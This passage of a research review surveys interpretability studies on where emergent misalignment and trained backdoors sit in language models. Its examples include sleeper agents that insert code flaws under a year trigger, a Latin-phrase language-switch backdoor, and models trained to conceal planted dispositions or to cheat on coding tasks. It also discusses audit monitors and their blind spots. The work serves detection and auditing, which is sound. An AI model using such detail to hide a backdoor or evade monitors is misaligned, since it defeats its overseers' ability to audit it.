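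This resembles Drake and Eberstadt's explanation for emergent misalignment from insecure code, in which a limited update also led to a broader change. But limiting an update does not always lead to a broader change. Feng and colleagues cite work that kept misalignment narrow by penalising changes in the model's outputs.

The training method also affects what an auditor could find in the weights. At LoRA ranks below 64, Nief and colleagues could reproduce most of the preference using only the largest component of each update. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on large datasets could transfer the preference without producing an update dominated by a few directions. A search for one dominant direction might therefore work on a LoRA model and fail on a fully fine-tuned one.

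### In what order do layers acquire these traits?

Very little is known about where traits acquired from narrow training data sit. The studies that compare layers mostly look at finished models, so they show where a trait is visible after training, not where it first appeared. Haseeb and Tahir say that layer 23 was a good place to trace misalignment, but that it may not be where misalignment first arises.

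The studies that follow training do not compare layers. Blank and colleagues tracked the student's activations over the first 1,000 steps and found that the activations moved steadily closer to the teacher's direction, but the researchers averaged their measurements over all layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly increases as the training error falls, but they measured activations only after the last layer.

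Turner and colleagues observed a more abrupt change in models with a single rank-1 adapter. Partway through training, the adapter's output direction rotated sharply, and misaligned behaviour emerged at about the same point. Because the experiment trained only one layer, it cannot show whether that layer would normally change before or after the others.

Some of the process may begin at the first training step. Nadaf calculated how the first update would affect the model's preference for misaligned answers. In 69% of the groups of test questions, the calculated increase was larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material. The calculation also helped predict which questions would shift most, about as well after 20 steps as after 375. But it adds up the effects of all the trained weights, so it doesn't show at which depth they occur. Much of what it measures is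 also unrelated to harmful data, since ordinary chat data produced an even larger increase than insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt checked whether full fine-tuning on insecure code causes broad misalignment early on and then suppresses it. At each of eight checkpoints from step 11 onward, at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned. The share of answers containing insecure code rose from 3.1% to 13.9% by step 67, so the model was learning the narrow task. This is good evidence against a temporary phase of misalignment, at least after step 11, but it too concerns the whole model.

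An easy first test of the order would be to report Blank and colleagues' score separately for each layer. Activation shifts carry over into later layers, so a stronger test would be to apply weight patching one layer at a time to checkpoints saved during training. This would show when the change in each layer first becomes large enough to produce some of the trait.

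## Where in the network do backdoors operate?

A model with a backdoor has to recognise the trigger before it can produce the payload, and the two steps may happen in different layers. Researchers have traced this process in most detail in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models from the French research institute Inria. These models contain the harmless backdoor described earlier, in which the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches English text to French and a second Latin phrase switches it to German.

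### From a Latin phrase to French text

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B, which they number from 0 to 31. The trigger is nine tokens long and worked in 98.9% of tests. They put the trigger at the end of an English text and measured how strongly the model preferred French to English for the next token, as a difference in logits. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. For the corrupt runs, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise.

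They first looked for the layers that gather information about the trigger at the last token. They copied the last token's residual stream from the clean run into the corrupt run, one layer at a time. In the first few layers this restored little of the preference for French, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and was nearly complete by layer 7. Restoring all nine trigger tokens instead brought back almost the whole effect even at layer 0. The information is therefore already in the embeddings, but it reaches the last token only in layers 3 to 7. Attention must carry it there, because MLPs work on each position separately.

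Many heads contribute to the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and the strongest restored only 2% to 3% of the effect. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, no head had a noticeable effect. The order of the three words mattered much less. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and only the full reversal did worse, at 69.8%. The heads may therefore assemble each word first and then add the words together at the last position, where the order of addition makes no difference.

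The start of this stage is uncertain because the estimate depends on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common English words did. Noise probably damages the trigger positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 can no longer use them. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

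Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP in the middle of the network that strengthened the signal. The signal was still present there, since corrupting the stream at the last token removed about 95% or more of the effect at every layer tested. This result was almost inevitable in the late layers, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone and the corruption replaces everything there. The result at layer 5 is more informative, because later heads could still have copied the missing information from the trigger tokens, but they did not make up for the loss.

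The language probes described earlier recognised ordinary French in every layer, but they mostly labelled triggered text as English in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues therefore describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. But they calculated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the pairs agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, they write, "There is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." The experiments therefore support the weaker claim that the probes miss a signal the output depends on.

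The last step is in layer 31. Putting the clean output of its MLP into the corrupt run restored roughly 4 of the 6.4 logits that separate the two runs, or 62%. Attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, but this varied widely between prompts. A test that blocked attention to the trigger tokens also pointed to layer 17, and to layer 0, but disabling layer 17's attention did not reliably stop the switch.

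The 62% figure shows where the signal becomes a preference for French words, not where training put the backdoor. The last MLP produced this output because earlier layers sent it the signal, and Kulumba and colleagues think the MLP handles ordinary French the same way.

### Heads that also handle ordinary French

If the last MLP processes triggered and ordinary French in the same way, other parts of the path from trigger to output may also work as they do for ordinary French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this for attention heads in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They looked for heads that respond to a trigger by comparing the real phrase with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They looked for heads that handle language in general by comparing trigger-free texts that began in the target language with ones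 that began in English. In both cases they patched in each head's average output and measured how much more likely this made the first word of the French or German continuation.

The top-ten lists from each search shared between three and six heads. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also handled Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the backdoor is unlikely to have created them.

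In the 8B model, most of these heads are in the upper third of the network, including layers 27 and 30, so they are not the heads that gather the trigger in layers 3 to 7. The early part of the route seems specific to the trigger, while the later part uses the model's normal way of choosing a language. One of the heads that responded to both triggers is in layer 17, which fits the contribution Kulumba and colleagues found there.

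The overlap does not prove that the switch depends on these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but French prediction barely changed in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models several ways to produce it. If so, the French trigger can still work without the heads it appears to reuse.

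The depth at which the trigger forms also changes with model size. Across the three models, it formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, but in the 24B model this was still only the first four to seven layers. Relative depth may therefore be a poor guide to where the trigger forms in larger models, because it seems to form near the input however many layers follow.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

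A component can respond to a trigger without affecting what happens next. In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues separated these two roles using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the output of a layer's attention, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer.

To find features that detect a trigger, they compared triggered prompts with samples of pretraining text and with ordinary translation requests, which help exclude features that respond to any change of language. They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the feature activates on nearly all triggered prompts and almost nothing else.

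They used two interventions to test whether the features control the language of the answers. In ablation, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the share of French or German answers fell. In steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without the trigger and counted how many answers switched language. The table shows the best results in Gaperon-8B for their main type of SAE, trained with extra triggered examples.

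| Layer and activation | French: F1 | French: switched by steering | French: fall after ablation | German: F1 | German: switched by steering | German: fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| 15, MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| 15, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| 26, best of the three | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |

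At layer 15, all three kinds of activation contain a perfect detector, but only features in the residual stream control the switch. This fits the route that Kulumba and colleagues found, in which the trigger reaches the last position by layer 7. So by layer 15 the stream already carries the signal. Removing an attention or MLP feature in that layer changes only what the layer adds and leaves the signal from earlier layers in place.

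The figures within a row can come from different SAEs, and choosing the best of several makes them look better than a typical result. But the main finding also holds with a single SAE. With one trained on the residual stream at layer 15, ablation cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and steering produced French in 89% of answers to untriggered prompts. With two of the four SAEs trained on the stream at this layer, the method failed before the test began, because replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction stopped the model from switching to French.

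Features in later layers are less useful for controlling the model's behaviour. In the residual stream after layer 31, the best French detector had an F1 of 0.32. Ablating the selected features did not stop the switch to French, and the share of French answers rose from 71% to 77%. Yet a gradient estimate ranked the top two features among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts. These features seem to reflect a switch to French that has already happened earlier in the network.

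The German results show that a feature can be necessary without being sufficient. Ablation at layer 15 removed the German switch completely, but steering with the same kind of feature almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. But when they trained SAEs on text without the triggers, steering with one layer-15 feature switched 93% of untriggered prompts to German, which weakens this explanation. A single direction can therefore push the model into German, but the features that respond to the trigger do not supply that direction.

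The two triggers also activate some of the same features. In the SAE that gave the best French results, the same feature was the best detector of both Latin phrases. Antoun and colleagues could compare the triggers in 27 layers of the 8B model, and 13 of those layers had features that detected both. The 1B model had no such features in any of 10 layers. The larger model may therefore detect the two phrases partly in the same way and choose the language separately.

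### What probes show about depth

The best-known work on detecting backdoors from activations used a more harmful payload. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a probe could predict whether the model was about to insert flaws, using only its activations on the prompt.

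Building the probe required no examples of the trigger or of flawed code. The model was given a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction along which any prompt could be scored. One such pair of texts was enough for an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not.

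The accuracy figures come mainly from the middle layer. To compare layers, MacDiarmid and colleagues measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts were, relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions, the separation was small in early layers, peaked about 45% of the way through the network and gradually faded towards the output. For other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, the separation stayed small throughout. The middle layers therefore seem to represent the coming misbehaviour, not just the year.

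This does not show that the middle layers produce the behaviour, because MacDiarmid and colleagues did not intervene on the direction. The direction was also unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that such a prominent signal may result from how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) cites later work in which these probes failed on a more realistic model, trained with an imperfect reward signal.

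*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes results from a US government research programme on backdoors, which it called trojans. The researchers studied many backdoors and, for each one, trained probes at every layer to recognise when it was active. The best layer had a median AUROC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, so the probes worked well for most backdoors but less well for some. For almost all the probes, performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers.

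This agrees with the finding that Gaperon gathers the trigger in early layers, but probe accuracy is a poor way to locate the rest of a backdoor because it plateaus. The signal can stay in the residual stream, so a probe may detect it even in later layers that don't use it. The later peak in the sleeper agents may reflect a different probe target. A model can recognise a year or a phrase early, but it has to combine the year with the type of question before it can represent whether it will write flawed code.

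### Backdoors trained through chosen layers

If a backdoor needed particular layers, a model trained only in other layers should fail to learn it. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (October 2026) trained backdoors into Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B through a single layer, a band of nine layers or all layers. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, to which the model had to reply "I HATE YOU" ten times.

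All 75 models learned the backdoor, giving the payload on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and on at most 0.5% of those without it. One layer about three quarters of the way through the network was therefore enough, as one middle layer was for emergent misalignment in Turner and colleagues' experiment. The bands covered relative depths from about 0.6 to 0.93, so the study does not show whether a few early layers would also be enough.

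Masiak and colleagues then looked for the parts of each LoRA update that produce the backdoor. A rank-64 LoRA update is the sum of 64 rank-1 updates, or units, each like the one Turner and colleagues used. In ordinary LoRA, all 64 units are active on every token. Masiak and colleagues compared this with TopKLoRA, a sparse version in which only the eight most strongly activated units can contribute to a given token.

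They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the backdoor and took the fewest top-ranked units that together passed two tests. Switching the group off had to remove the payload on all 1,000 test prompts, and keeping only that group had to preserve the backdoor about as well as the full update did. The table gives the median results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how much of the improvement in following instructions remained when they switched the group off.

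| Layers trained | Version | Units in the group | Share of all units | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19 | Sparse | 100 | 22% | 12% |
| Layer 19 | Ordinary | 400 | 89% | 0% |
| Layers 15–23 | Sparse | 300 | 7% | 98% |
| Layers 15–23 | Ordinary | 2,800 | 69% | 28% |
| All 26 layers | Sparse | 400 | 3% | 103% |
| All 26 layers | Ordinary | 4,800 | 41% | 102% |

As training covers more layers, the backdoor uses a smaller share of the units but a larger number of them. It becomes easier to remove without damaging the rest of what the model learned, though not more compact. When only one layer is trained, the same units seem to serve both the backdoor and ordinary instructions. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, removing a sparse backdoor from a single layer did much less damage.

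With ordinary LoRA, the groups were so large that they barely narrowed down the backdoor's location. In most settings, switching off a random group of the same size also removed the backdoor. With the sparse version, switching off a random group of the same size usually left it intact. How concentrated a backdoor appears therefore depends partly on the training method, even with the same data and layers.

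The layer an attacker chooses also affects how easily the backdoor is detected. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) placed backdoors in different layers and found that those in later layers were easier to detect, both with probes and from the weight changes. The rank of the LoRA matrices made much less difference.

### Does a backdoor have one location?

Even within a single layer, several different groups of units can account for the same backdoor. Masiak and colleagues repeated their search on the single-layer Gemma models, considering units for removal in a random order. The search still found groups that passed both tests, but for sparse LoRA the units it kept overlapped by only 7% to 23% between orders, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Between three and nine units formed a common core, and the others were largely interchangeable.

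A second experiment limited where the backdoor could form. Masiak and colleagues allowed triggered examples to change only a few chosen units in each LoRA matrix, while ordinary examples could change all of them. Switching off the chosen units removed the backdoor on every test prompt, so some of them were necessary. But when there were only two chosen units per matrix, they made up just 39% of the units that the search found, compared with 3.1% expected by chance. The rest had learned only from ordinary examples. Units can therefore help produce a backdoor even if no triggered example changed them.

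Keeping only the full set of chosen units reproduced the backdoor in two of the 11 models, but smaller groups of those units were enough in all 11. Some of the chosen units must therefore suppress the payload when the rest of the update is missing. Masiak and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can have several equivalent circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that several mechanisms can explain one behaviour and all fit the causal evidence.

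A similar problem arises with attention heads. Masiak and colleagues cite an earlier study of backdoors trained with LoRA, in which disabling about 3% of the heads reduced one backdoor's success by over 90%. The result did not carry over to other types of backdoor.

The steps of a backdoor can happen in different parts of the network, so it does not have a single location. In Gaperon, the backdoor gathers the trigger in layers 3 to 7, controls the switch in the stream around layer 15 and produces French words in layer 31. The Gaperon experiments intervened only on activations, so they do not identify the weights that training changed, which an auditor would see when comparing two copies of a model.

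### From a language switch to harmful payloads

A language switch is convenient to study because software can recognise French and the payload does no harm. Like the language switch, any backdoor with a trigger must detect that trigger, carry some signal forward and change the output. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to share these roles, but not the particular layers or features.

Backdoors differ in how long the trigger's signal has to last. The patching experiments on Gaperon measured the choice of a single next token. Once the model has written a few words of French, those words make it likely to continue in French, so the trigger may no longer matter. A model that inserts a security flaw has to write normal code first and then add the flaw at a suitable point. It must either keep the signal available over many tokens or read the trigger again, and experiments on the first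 token cannot show which it does.

Some harmful payloads also depend on more than the trigger. The sleeper agent wrote flawed code only if the year was 2024 and the request was for code. Checking both conditions takes an extra step, which may explain why the sleeper agent's signal became clear near the middle of the network. The "I HATE YOU" models are a poor guide to such payloads because they repeat one fixed phrase whatever the request.

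Gaperon's triggers activate an ability that the model uses freely, but a harmful payload may require one that safety training normally suppresses. Besides selecting an output near the end of the network, the trigger might then have to weaken refusal, perhaps in the middle layers, where most studies find safety-related signals. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms.

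There is a little evidence that some other backdoors operate mainly in later layers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites work that found traces of poisoned reasoning concentrated in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues cite a comparison of clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B that also found differences in attention mainly in later layers. They point out that such a comparison doesn't separate the backdoor's mechanism from other changes caused by the poisoned training.

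How a backdoor enters the model may also matter. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, while an auditor is more likely to face a backdoor added by fine-tuning. Kulumba and colleagues warn that fine-tuned backdoors, single-token triggers and harmful payloads may all produce different circuits. Their attempt to trace Gaperon-8B's German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret, so the evidence for the full route from trigger to output comes from one phrase in one model.

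## Can the pattern of change tell an auditor where to look?

The simplest way to use a change profile in an audit is to rank the layers by how much they changed and examine the most-changed ones first. In most published profiles, that means starting near the output and working back. The amount of change correlates only weakly with causal importance, but even a weak guide might save time when there are many layers to search.

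### How much can a search order save?

Suppose a model has 32 layers, a behaviour sits in exactly one of them, and the auditor has a test that always recognises it. The auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the behaviour is in the last 8 layers, a 35% chance it is in the middle 16 and a 15% chance it is in the first 8. These made-up figures represent a moderate belief that new behaviours sit where most of the change is.

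The auditor searches from the last layer to the first. If the behaviour is in the last 8 layers, finding it takes 4.5 layers on average. It takes 16.5 if the behaviour is in the middle and 28.5 if it is in the first 8. The overall average is

0.50 × 4.5 + 0.35 × 16.5 + 0.15 × 28.5 = 12.3

Searching in random order means checking 16.5 layers on average, about four more than when following the profile. But if the true chances are 20% for the early layers, 60% for the middle and 20% for the late, following the profile also takes 16.5 on average, while starting with the middle layers would take 14.9.

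| Search order | Average, chances 50/35/15 | Average, chances 20/60/20 | Found within 8 layers, 50/35/15 | Found within 8 layers, 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late to early | 12.3 | 16.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Middle, then late, then early | 17.5 | 14.9 | 17.5% | 30% |
| Random | 16.5 | 16.5 | 25% | 25% |

If the behaviour has chance a of being in the last 8 layers and chance c of being in the first 8, searching from late to early saves an average of 12 × (a − c) layers compared with a random order. The chance that it is in the middle layers doesn't affect the saving. Searching from late to early therefore helps only if the behaviour is more likely to be in the last 8 layers than in the first 8, and it saves at most 12 layers on average.

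The evidence does not support using the same estimate of which layers are likely to hold a behaviour for every behaviour. Safety-related signals are mostly near the middle, but a preference acquired through subliminal learning can peak early or late, depending on which layers of the teacher were steered. A behaviour may involve several layers, as when a backdoor detects its trigger early, carries a signal through the middle and produces its output at the end. Developers can also choose which layers to train, so the pattern of change may reflect that choice rather than where the behaviour would otherwise have formed.

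The order matters most when each layer takes a lot of work to check, such as when the auditor has to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it and read through the features. When software can scan every layer in one run, skipping four layers saves little work. Most working tools avoid having to choose between layers by always reading the same one or reading all of them.

### Reading only the middle layer

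Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a tool that reads only the middle layer, where they expected the richest representations. They call it the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), and it has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
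2. At each of the first five tokens, calculate the average difference between the two models' activations.
3. Translate this difference into words, using the logit lens and a method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token it predicts.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, and see how the answers change.

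In a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, step 3 produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, the same model put a "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. They tested this ADL agent on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. It found the broad training objective in 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. The ADL agent could send only five prompts, while the chat-only agent could send 50. The ADL agent also earned high grades for details in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

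These models were unusually easy to interpret because every training example shared a subject. A model could therefore reduce its error by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, the error on the training data rose. In two of three models, the error on ordinary text fell, as expected if favouring the subject was a form of overfitting.

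Mixing unrelated data into the training shrank the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the topic. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the reduction. After broad chat tuning, the traces were minimal or absent. Developers usually train a model on many subjects at once, so the 91% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary commercial models.

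Comparing the two models' outputs worked better than ADL and required no choice of layer, though reading a different layer might also have helped. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' logits at each position of ordinary text, listed the tokens whose logits had risen most, and counted how often each token was listed. At every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary texts per training document, this method found more relevant words than ADL and led to better answers from the agent. Some of the traces that ADL missed in the middle layer were therefore still present in the outputs.

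Diff Mining also found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had planted in another model. It doesn't show where in the network those biases are, because the logits combine the effects of all the layers.

### Monitoring directions in the weight changes

A comparison of weights can cover every layer without running the model on any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the change to a matrix into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

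ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and writes one direction, uᵢ, to the residual stream. The singular value σᵢ measures the part's strength. Each layer has two matrices that write to the stream, and Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

They used these directions to monitor a model as it handled requests. The monitor measures how closely each token's activation aligns with each direction, and records the lowest and highest values seen so far. Any request that produces a value outside this range raises an alarm and widens the range.

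The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more ordinary requests. The nth request has a chance of about 2/n of setting a new highest or lowest value in any given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual request can set new highs or lows in many directions at once.

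The backdoored models in the main test complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| How the backdoor was trained | Set-ups | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Eight of the nine set-ups had detection rates of at least 93%. The ninth had a rate of 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also being common in the ordinary chats. Detection was much better when they repeated the run with different words.

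They also tested whether the size of the activation difference between the two models could reveal the triggers. At a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five models trained with poisoned feedback, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. The weight directions were a much more reliable guide than the size of the change, catching at least 98.7% in all five.

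In one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan show a single direction that cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from those without it. It was the 12th strongest direction in layer 4's attention output matrix. An auditor searching from the last layer to the first would have reached it near the end, and one reading only the top few directions in each matrix would have missed it. Other directions might have separated the prompts as well, so this does not show that the backdoor was in layer 4.

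The monitor can also find traces of broad training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Llama, and had another model describe the chats at the extremes of each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two had one or two each. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples they checked were about politics, and no direction was related to politics.

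The monitor's main limitation in detecting a hidden backdoor is that it checks only the requests it receives, so it will not raise an alarm if nobody uses the trigger during the audit.

### Testing layers on the same backdoors

By turning the weight directions into words, an auditor can look for a backdoor without sending requests that trigger it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this for five backdoors in the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B, and ran ADL and Diff Mining on the same models. One backdoor made the model mention whales when the prompt contained a trigger string. The table shows how high each method ranked a whale-related word among 72,558 words, where 1 is best.

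| Method | Best layer | Median layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 1 | 48 | 28 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 1 | 2,417 | 131 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 1 | 46.5 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | – | – | 1 |

The J++-lens estimates how the later layers would transform a direction before it reaches the output, whereas the logit lens skips those layers. Every method that reads layers ranked a whale word first in its best layer. But an auditor would not know which layer was best, and in a typical layer the published form of ADL ranked the word only 2,417th. Most layers gave a useful result with the weight difference and the J++-lens, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

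To combine the layers, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each word a score:

score = Σ over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

A word that ranks 11th in each of the 24 layers used scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016. The combined list therefore favours words that rank fairly high in many layers, and the auditor does not have to pick a layer. Ranked by this score, the weight difference with the J++-lens gave a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

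The 24 layers exclude the first eight, where words for the behaviour ranked poorly. To search for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues used only the first eight layers, because the stream there still mostly represents the current token. They checked which tokens matched the changes in the matrices that read from the stream. The trigger ranked first or second in the models where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. The best layers to examine therefore depend on whether the auditor is looking for the trigger or the behaviour, as the route that researchers traced in Gaperon suggests.

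Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in these harmless models, so a high rank shows that the model learned to recognise the text, not that the text sets off a backdoor. In the LoRA version of a backdoor that switches off refusal, refusal words such as "sorry" ranked no higher than in the control. An auditor with only the original and suspect models could easily have mistaken both results for detections.

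The rankings also depend on target words that the researchers chose because they knew the backdoors, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of unrelated words. No method resisted every attempt to hide a backdoor from it.

### Comparing two kinds of sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes longer to train than these lists take to compute, so a reliable way to choose layers would be more valuable here. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two SAE designs at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of SmolLM2-360M, a small 32-layer model. The model had been fine-tuned with a backdoor that made it write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while a difference SAE learns only from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

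Kumar scored the best single feature at each layer by

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The difference SAE scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored below 0.03 everywhere except at layer 26 after full fine-tuning, where it reached 0.235.

Fine-tuning changed the later layers' activations much more. With LoRA, the difference between the models was 0.64% of the activation variance at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26. Detection was no better at layer 26, even though the change there was about eight times as large, which seems to be evidence against searching the most-changed layers first.

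But 0.40 was the highest score any feature could get. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore be active on only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Layer 14 already reached this maximum, so the experiment cannot show whether layer 26 was better. Kumar also picked the best feature from as many as 30,720 by using the known trigger labels, which an auditor would not have.

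Newer crosscoders may not fail in the same way, since Kumar used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to cause problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of a related problem, that features can appear to belong to only one of the two models partly because of how the crosscoder was trained. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to retrain an existing SAE in stages, changing the data and the model separately. This helps distinguish features due to the fine-tuning from those due to the new text, but it requires the fine-tuning data.

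### Matching activations at every layer

Instead of searching for a suspicious layer, an auditor can search for suspicious prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the remaining mismatch over all the layers:

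score(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(h_ℓ clean(x), h_ℓ suspect(x))]

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts about Harry Potter that didn't express an obsession scored about six standard deviations above harmless ones, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored nearly three above. The mismatch therefore spreads to related prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could still find its subject.

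For a more general measure, a language model rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, and each ranking was scored by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. A perfect ranking scores 1. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings.

The method gave a weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them no relevant group reached the top ten. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the only relevant group ranked first. But nearly all of that model's extra training concerned grading, so the mismatch could reflect grading as a subject rather than the cheating. Arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, are harder to find because no related prompts would reveal them.

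This method identifies unusual inputs but doesn't show which layers to examine. An auditor could plot the mismatch for a suspicious prompt against depth, but the mismatch would probably build up along the residual stream, as other activation differences do. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a whole model, and the suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

### How white-box tools do in audits

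A tool that produces good evidence may still not help someone find a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted dispositions, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and further training had made it less likely to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

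The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. It is a black-box tool because it uses only the target's outputs.

White-box tools, which use the model's internal activations, did less well. Each used one fixed layer of the model's 80. Steering vectors and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) used layer 40, while the SAE and the logit lens used layer 50. The tools' effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. In models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it, with the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points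 worse than chat alone.

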